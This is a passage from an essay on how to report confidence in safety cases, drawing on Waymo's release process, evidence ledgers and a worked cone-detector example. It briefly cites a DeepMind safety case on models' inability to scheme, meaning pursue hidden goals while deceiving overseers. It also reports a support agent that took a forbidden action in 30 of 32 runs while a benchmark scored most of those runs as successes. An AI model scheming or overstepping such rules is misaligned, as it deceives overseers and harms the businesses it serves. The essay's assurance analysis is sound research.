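Without a required number, developers must set their own decision rules. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to show that a vehicle is ready. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, has published two unusually detailed accounts of its method.

The 2023 account describes a "case credibility assessment" with three parts:

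- *Credibility of the argument*: whether each acceptance criterion is reasonable, and whether all the criteria together support the claim that the service is safe.
- *Credibility of the evidence*: whether engineers produced it rigorously, and whether it covers everything it needs to cover.
- *Credibility of the implementation*: whether the company actually does what the safety case describes, which it checks through audits and monitoring.

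The second part includes a "confidence assessment", which examines the quality of the methods but doesn't produce a probability. In one of these methods, Waymo compares its system with a model of an alert human driver on how well each avoids collisions. The test covers only conflicts that other road users start, so other methods have to assess how often the Waymo car would cause one.

Waymo writes its arguments in tables instead of diagrams. Each table lists arguments and their evidence, with two more columns for limitations and counter-arguments, which Favarò and colleagues added to reduce confirmation bias. In the counter-arguments column, writers have to name an alternative approach and explain why they rejected it. This is useful, but an alternative approach is not counter-evidence, so a team could fill in the column conscientiously without mentioning a test that the car failed.

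Different people write the safety case and run the tests, and another reviewer checks for bias. They all work inside the company, so they are less independent than an outside assessor would be.

### Twelve criteria and no total

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains how Waymo decides whether to release a new version of its automated driving system. The company uses twelve criteria, including cybersecurity, predicted collision rates, compliance with traffic rules, and interactions with pedestrians and cyclists. Some are measures of driving, and others are checks that engineers have finished a process, such as analysing hazards.

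The company sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation. This prevents a team from seeing a result of 93% and then deciding that 90% was enough. But the paper doesn't give the targets, so outsiders can't judge how strict they are. The paper argues that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks after they have settled which measures to use.

The expert responsible for each method reports on the new version and recommends targets. A committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a safety board makes the final decision.

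The board has no overall score, so people combine the results by judgement. Favarò and colleagues write that a full numerical total of the risks from such different sources is "not currently achievable". Judgement avoids false precision, but a committee can overlook one bad result among eleven good ones, just as an average can hide one. No criterion takes formal priority, and a single failing indicator seldom leads to a finding of unreasonable risk.

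There are some protections against this. Any individual risk that stays above "very low" after engineers try to reduce it becomes an escalated issue, which needs its own review and has a deadline. Single events have also blocked releases or restricted the service. The 2023 paper says that missing a target delays approval, but neither paper explains how far below target a result can be before the board must refuse.

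The board can also approve a release with restrictions. It can exclude dense fog from the operating domain, release the new version to a few cars first, limit the fleet's total mileage or allow more driving in some cities than in others. These restrictions can make a release acceptable at a level of confidence that wouldn't justify an unrestricted one.

In the earlier example, the system has one accident in 10,000 hours if the case is wrong. A cap of 10,000 hours would then limit the expected number of accidents before the next review to about one, compared with 1,000 over 10 million hours. The cap leaves the 1% doubt and the hourly risk unchanged, so its value depends on whether the company can recognise a wrong case from so little driving. Even a single accident would suggest a wrong case rather than bad luck, because under the claimed rate there would be only about one chance in 1,000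 of any accident in that time.

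## What should be reported alongside a confidence or sufficiency figure?

Waymo's safety board sees results for twelve criteria before it decides on a release. People outside a company usually see much less, sometimes only a single number.

In a safety case, Google DeepMind argues that its models are unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while deceiving the people who oversee them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the case contained no analysis of how critical each claim was or how much confidence it needed. The paper recommends asking developers how confident they are in the top claim, or at least which parts they think are weakest. The second answer is probably more useful, because a reviewer can start work on a weak part straight away.

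The table below lists eleven items that should accompany a confidence or sufficiency figure. Various groups have proposed them, mostly one or two at a time. Some come from work on AI agents, where systems change quickly. For example, *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends that an assurance argument track changed assumptions, remaining unknowns and events that invalidate it.

| Report this | Error it prevents | Basis |
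|---|---|---|
| The exact claim, model version and operating domain | Applying an old result to a new model or different roads | *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* |
| The weakest subclaims | Overlooking a failed subclaim behind a good average | *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* |
| Missing evidence, claim by claim | Taking silence for good news | *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* |
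| Counter-evidence and what the team did about it | Diluting a bad result or dropping it | Inference from Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples |
| Open defeaters and accepted doubts, with who accepted them | Closing a doubt by changing its label, as with the Nimrod | *Defeater Cards* for the record; the Nimrod inquiry for the name |
| Belief, disbelief and uncertainty as separate numbers | Confusing no tests with bad tests | Herd and colleagues |
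| The combination rule, its dependence assumptions and the range under other rules | Mistaking the effect of a formula for the effect of evidence | Bloomfield and Rushby |
| Sensitivity to the least certain inputs | Treating a fragile pass as a firm one | American nuclear guidance |
| Who made the judgements, how, and how far they differed | Taking one person's guess for a consensus | *Defeater Cards*, plus inference for the spread |
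| The decision rule, fixed beforehand | Moving the threshold after seeing the result | Waymo's release process |
| Events that void the figure | Quoting a figure that has expired | *Accountable partial understanding* |

A confidence or sufficiency figure needs a specific claim alongside it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* ties each claim to a particular system configuration, set of tasks, environment and body of evidence, and warns against assuming that the evidence still holds after a material change. For example, "Version 3.1 finds at least 95% of cones on dry highways in daylight" is much better than "The cone detector is safe", because an engineer can test it and a driver can see that it doesn't cover rain.

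The assessors' names and methods matter because most of the inputs are judgements. *Defeater Cards* has fields for the contributors' expertise, the automated tools they used and any disagreements among reviewers. One of its sample cards concerns a drone whose sensors sometimes give conflicting readings about whether there is an obstacle ahead. According to the card, the problem delayed evasive action in two of eight test flights and appeared in 15% of 100 missions. A reader can ask how the eight flights relate to the 100 missions because the card gives these figures instead of just "moderate risk".

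An assessor can also sign what Bloomfield and Rushby call a sentencing statement. In the version in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, the assessor declares, among other things, that they understand the system, have actively looked for doubts and have identified what evidence could disprove the claim. That evidence forms part of the list of voiding events.

For the cone detector, those events would include retraining, a new camera, a new style of cone and a breached safety performance indicator. The list should also include an expiry date, since a contractor may change cones without telling the carmaker. Diemert describes assurance cases as increasingly used as models throughout a system's life, and a figure taken from such a case needs a date because the case may change afterwards.

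### Evidence ledgers

An evidence ledger lists everything that a case has to establish and the state of the evidence for each entry. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* builds one from 456 recorded runs in which a language model handles technical support for simulated customers of a telecom company. Each entry names the system, the requirement, the situations in which the requirement applies and the evidence that would be enough. It then has one of three labels:

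- *Established*: the evidence meets the standard set for this entry.
- *Addressed but not established*: a method in use can check the requirement, but the evidence doesn't meet the standard.
- *Unaddressed*: no method in use can check the requirement.

When an entry falls short, the report also needs to give the reason. The reason may be a counterexample, too few relevant cases, no evidence yet, an unsettled assumption, or evidence from a different system or setting. These problems call for different work, so an engineer learns more from the reason than from a low score.

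The ledger covers 20 rules for the support agent. Seven had no violations, so they count as established for this set of runs. The other 13 had at least one. One of the 13 forbids the agent from restoring a phone line after seeing that its contract has ended. The agent broke this rule in 30 of the 32 runs where the situation arose. The benchmark scored 22 of those 30 runs as successes because it checked only the outcome.

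A software gate that blocks the forbidden action would establish that this rule holds in every run, provided that all such actions pass through the gate. This would apply only to a system with the gate, and none of the 456 recorded runs used one. The ledger therefore records the gated system as a separate deployment, with no evidence yet on the other 19 rules. Similarly, if a carmaker retrains its cone detector, the retraining may fix the fault, but the old test results came from a different detector.

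A report of no failures should also state how many relevant cases were tested. The support agent never broke the rule against making more than one tool call per message, which applied in all 456 runs. These runs covered 114 tasks, each attempted four times. If the tasks are the independent units, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 2.6%. Treating every run as independent would lower the bound to about 0.7%, but that would be the same mistake as counting four neighbouring cones as four separate tests. A result of "no missed cones in fog" gives no evidence about performance in fog if the test images contain no fog.

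For the cone detector, a ledger would list recall on the test cones and recall on the road separately. The count establishes the first, but the second needs a named population of roads and a required level of confidence.

In 49 of the 456 runs, no method found a fault. The study doesn't count these runs as compliant, because each method detects only particular faults. It also adds a line to the ledger for rules that nobody has written down, and marks it unaddressed. Adding a method can't increase the number of unaddressed entries if the list of requirements stays the same. Discovering a new requirement can increase it, so a longer list of gaps may mean that the team has looked harder.

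### When to withhold the figure

Some items on the reporting list only qualify an overall figure. Others should stop a team from publishing one:

- unresolved counter-evidence on a subclaim that the top claim needs
- no evidence at all for such a subclaim, or for an essential part of it
- an open defeater that, if correct, would defeat such a subclaim or the reasoning that connects it to the top claim
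- evidence from another model version or operating domain, with no argument for why it still applies.

Open defeaters are the strongest reason not to calculate confidence at all until they are settled, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* adds that any confidence attached to the claims above an unsettled defeater is meaningless. The reviewers of DeepMind's case likewise didn't explore confidence any further, because nobody had shown that the case was logically sound or dealt with its defeaters.

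When an action fails a gate, Misra and colleagues record its total score as "None" instead of zero, so it can't appear at the bottom of a ranking as if it were merely a poor option. Their report gives the first failed check and all the others, because a team told only about the first may fix it and assume the work is done. Software also needs a way to represent the absence of a defensible decision, and *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) compares earlier assurance methods partly by whether they can do so.

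A team that withholds an overall confidence figure because the field record contradicts the claim can still publish a ceiling, which is its confidence in the weakest necessary subclaim. A Bayesian could fairly object that withholding the figure alone loses information, because a probability always exists and the assessor's confidence in this case is low. Reporting "No overall figure; at most 0.05" keeps that information and is hard to misuse. For a subclaim with no evidence, there may be no useful ceiling, because any low number would be a guess.

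Teams can still calculate any figure they like for internal use. The 0.17 in the cyberattack case was calculated with two defeaters still open, so by the study's own rule it is meaningless as a statement of confidence. It still helped to rank the defeaters, but it shouldn't be reported to the person who approves the system.

The rule should also define what counts as counter-evidence. Ten missed cones among thousands don't contradict a claim of 95% recall, so the team should set a threshold before it sees the data. Otherwise, people hoping for a good result could dismiss a bad one as chance.

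When assessors disagree, dependence is unknown, or minor doubts have been accepted, the team should usually report a range rather than withhold the figure. If the range crosses the decision threshold, the team can still publish it, but the verdict should be "undecided".

### Sensitivity analysis

Suppose the company that makes the cone detector plans a trial with 200 cars, only in dry daylight. This narrower claim doesn't need the subclaim about night and rain, and there is no field record yet, so three subclaims remain. The company decided in advance to multiply their confidences and start the trial if the product is at least 0.70. The product is 0.90 × 0.87 × 0.93 = 0.73, so the trial can start.

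A sensitivity analysis changes the inputs and checks whether the decision changes too. The simplest version changes one input at a time.

| Input | Value used | Plausible range | Overall figure across that range | Trial fails below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The requirements are adequate | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.69 to 0.77 | 0.87 |
| The test images represent the roads | 0.87 | 0.60 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.84 |
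| Recall is at least 95% on roads like those in the images | 0.93 | 0.74 to 0.93 | 0.58 to 0.73 | 0.89 |

Each range includes values that would stop the trial. The last column is often the most useful, because an assessor who can't choose between 0.80 and 0.90 for the test images can still see that the choice matters. Changing one input at a time can make a result look safer than it is. Here, the figure is 0.38 when all three inputs are at the low end of their ranges.

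The method of combining opinions can matter as much as the opinions. Suppose three assessors gave 0.60, 0.87 and 0.95 for the test images, and the team used the middle value. Averaging the same three figures gives 0.81, which would lower the overall figure to 0.68 and stop the trial. A report that gives only the 0.87 therefore leaves out the combining method, which decides the outcome here.

The report should also state how the doubts are assumed to depend on one another. The recall figure already depends on the assumption that the images represent the roads, so multiplying those two confidences is correct and gives 0.81. Doubts about the requirements may be correlated with doubts about the testing. The overall figure is 0.71 if they never coincide, 0.73 if they are independent, and 0.81 if they overlap as much as possible. When the correlation is unknown, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend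 a "what if" comparison like this one, with a closer look if the difference is significant. The difference is not significant here because the trial passes in all three cases, and the doubt about the test images matters far more.

If the figure comes from a weighted score, the weights should be reported too. Misra and colleagues give physical consequences a weight of 0.30 and the quality of the evidence a weight of 0.15. They say these are choices made for one release of their software, and they ask users to publish the separate scores and try other plausible weights.

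Sensitivity can also help to decide what to investigate next, though a formula may give it little influence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* ranks defeaters by adding the probability that each is correct to the confidence that the team would gain by refuting it, then dividing by the effort. Its two examples score (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38 and (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85. Without the gains of 0.08 and 0.03, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81, so the formula mostly ranks defeaters by how likely they are to be correct and how little effort they take to check. The paper notes that the weights will have a significant effect and suggests testing them.

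The verdict for the trial should be "undecided". Suppose the company starts the trial anyway, because 200 cars with attentive drivers pose little risk, and two months later wants to extend it to driving at night and in rain.

### A one-page report for the cone detector

The report below is for the people deciding on that extension. The count of 2,440 test cones comes from Herd and Heinemann's simulator example, and everything else is invented.

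| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 3.1 is safe enough to slow the car at highway construction zones while the driver watches, by day and night, in dry weather and rain |
| Overall figure | Withheld; at most 0.05. The field record contradicts a necessary subclaim, and another has no evidence from real rain |
| Weakest subclaims | The field record, then the test images; night and rain can't be ranked without evidence from rain |
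| Counter-evidence | In recordings from 40 construction zones, the detector found 1,104 of 1,200 cones (92%). Of the 96 misses, 71 were a new slim cone. Retraining has not started |
| Open defeaters | The test images contain no slim cones |
| Accepted doubts | Dirty cones. The head of vehicle safety accepted this doubt for the 200-car trial only |
| Combination rule | The claim needs all five subclaims, so the weakest sets the ceiling, whatever the dependence between them. Other rules were not applied |
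| Sensitivity | No improvement in the other four subclaims would raise the ceiling |
| Assessors | Two engineers from the team and one from outside, who judged separately before meeting. They differed by more than 0.1 only on the test images (0.2 to 0.7) |
| Decision rule | Set before the trial: extend only if all five subclaims are established and their product is at least 0.80 |
| Void after | Retraining, a new camera, another new cone style, a breached indicator, more than 200 cars, or three months |

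| Subclaim | Evidence for it | Missing evidence or counter-evidence | Belief, disbelief, uncertainty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The requirements are adequate | Hazard analysis and an outside review | Effect of false detections in dense traffic | 0.80, 0, 0.20 | Established, with one gap noted |
| The test images represent the roads | Images from six regions | No slim cones | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | Not established: open defeater |
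| Recall is at least 95% on roads like those in the images | 2,334 of 2,440 cones found | How often neighbouring cones are missed together | 0.86, 0, 0.14 | Established for those roads only |
| Detection holds at night and in rain | For rain, none. On two dry roads at night, 288 of 300 cones found | Any test in real rain | 0, 0, 1 | Unaddressed in rain |
| The field record shows no excess of misses | None | 96 misses in 1,200 cones, where 60 would be the limit | 0, 0.90, 0.10 | Not established: contradicted |

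Someone at the same company could describe this detector as "confidence 0.9" by averaging the three confidences from before the trial (0.90, 0.87 and 0.93) and leaving out the other two subclaims. But if the claim needs all three of those subclaims, no valid rule for combining them could give more than 0.87, the lowest of the three, even with the other two left out.

A reader who has only the 0.9 figure can approve the extension, refuse it or ask for more information. With the report, the board can refuse immediately, without arguing about whether 0.9 is high enough. The field result is unlikely to be bad luck, because even if every four neighbouring cones are treated as one observation, these counts alone give only about a 1% probability that recall on the trial roads is 95% or more.

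The board can also decide what to do with the 200 cars already driving. The detector found 109 of 180 slim cones, or 61%, and 995 of 1,020 other cones, or 97.5%. The board might therefore continue the trial only in regions that don't use slim cones. But the team identified slim cones as the explanation after looking at the misses, and a search through enough features of the recordings will usually find one that seems to explain them. New recordings from those regions should confirm the 97.5% before anyone relies on it.

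The budget is also easier to settle. Another 10,000 images like the old ones would narrow the estimate for roads that the detector already handles. Retraining on slim cones could remove up to 71 of the 96 misses, and a week of driving in wet weather would produce the first evidence from real rain. The board can't tell from the report whether the detector will be safe in rain or how version 3.2 will perform.

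### Objections to a longer report

One objection is length. Most of the practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed already saw extra work as a barrier to assessing confidence, and *Defeater Cards* acknowledges that a team has to balance completeness against time and money. For the cone detector, most of the entries should already be in the safety case, so writing the page mostly means copying them. If they aren't there, the team hasn't done some of the necessary work, which is a more serious problem than not having the page. One page can't hold hundreds of subclaims, but it can list those that are unaddressed, contradicted or under challenge and refer to the full ledger for the rest. If there is room for only three lines, they should probably be the exact claim, the strongest evidence against it and the decision rule.

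A harder objection is that a form with all eleven boxes filled may reassure readers more than it should, and a team can fill the boxes with trivial doubts. *Defeater Cards* suggests some safeguards, including outside assessments and automated searches of logs and past failures for doubts the team has left out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends another that takes little effort. Reviewers should form their own view of the weakest parts, and if possible of the remaining risk, before they read the developer's. If the two lists of weak parts have little in common, at least one side has missed something. None of these measures reveals a danger that nobody has thought of, and the ledger's line for unwritten requirements only reminds readers that such dangers may exist.

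Companies may also worry that publishing an open defeater would reveal secrets. For example, a defeater could describe a sticker that makes cones invisible to the camera, which would help anyone who wanted to cause a crash. The literature offers little guidance on this. *Defeater Cards* addresses contributors' privacy and recommends recording their professional background instead of personal identifiers. That conflicts slightly with naming whoever accepted a doubt, but the public version can give the person's job title while the company keeps the name on file.

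Something similar could work for security and trade secrets. The public report would say "one open defeater, withheld for security reasons, seen by the regulator", while the regulator would receive the details. Readers would then know that there is a gap and who has examined it. But a company shouldn't be able to withhold the status of a subclaim, because publishing "contradicted" reveals no design secret. It is less clear whether companies should be able to withhold their decision thresholds, as Waymo does.

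The last objection is that many people will read only the number. This happened with the summary of the 1975 reactor study, and a second page of caveats wouldn't have helped. The strongest remedy is to withhold the figure. A team that does publish one can give a range instead of a single value and name the weakest subclaim in the same sentence, as in "0.50 to 0.80, depending mainly on whether the test images represent the roads".

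*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends stating the chance that something goes wrong, because people take more risks when the same odds are described favourably. Patients, for instance, are more willing to take a drug when they hear that 90% of people have no side effects than when they hear that 10% do. A safety report following this advice would say "a 27% chance that the claim is false" instead of "73% confidence".

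The same study proposes a visual summary for executives, with separate ratings for the evidence, the argument, the degree of agreement among outside experts and the calculated confidence. This is better than one number, but executives still couldn't tell from it that the problem is slim cones. The study also recommends testing any such display on its intended readers, in a randomised trial if possible, and keeping its designers out of the feedback sessions. For the cone detector, half of a group of managers could receive the one-page report and the other half "confidence 0.9" with the same tables in an appendix. After five minutes, each manager would say which subclaim the evidence contradicts and whether to extend the detector's trial.
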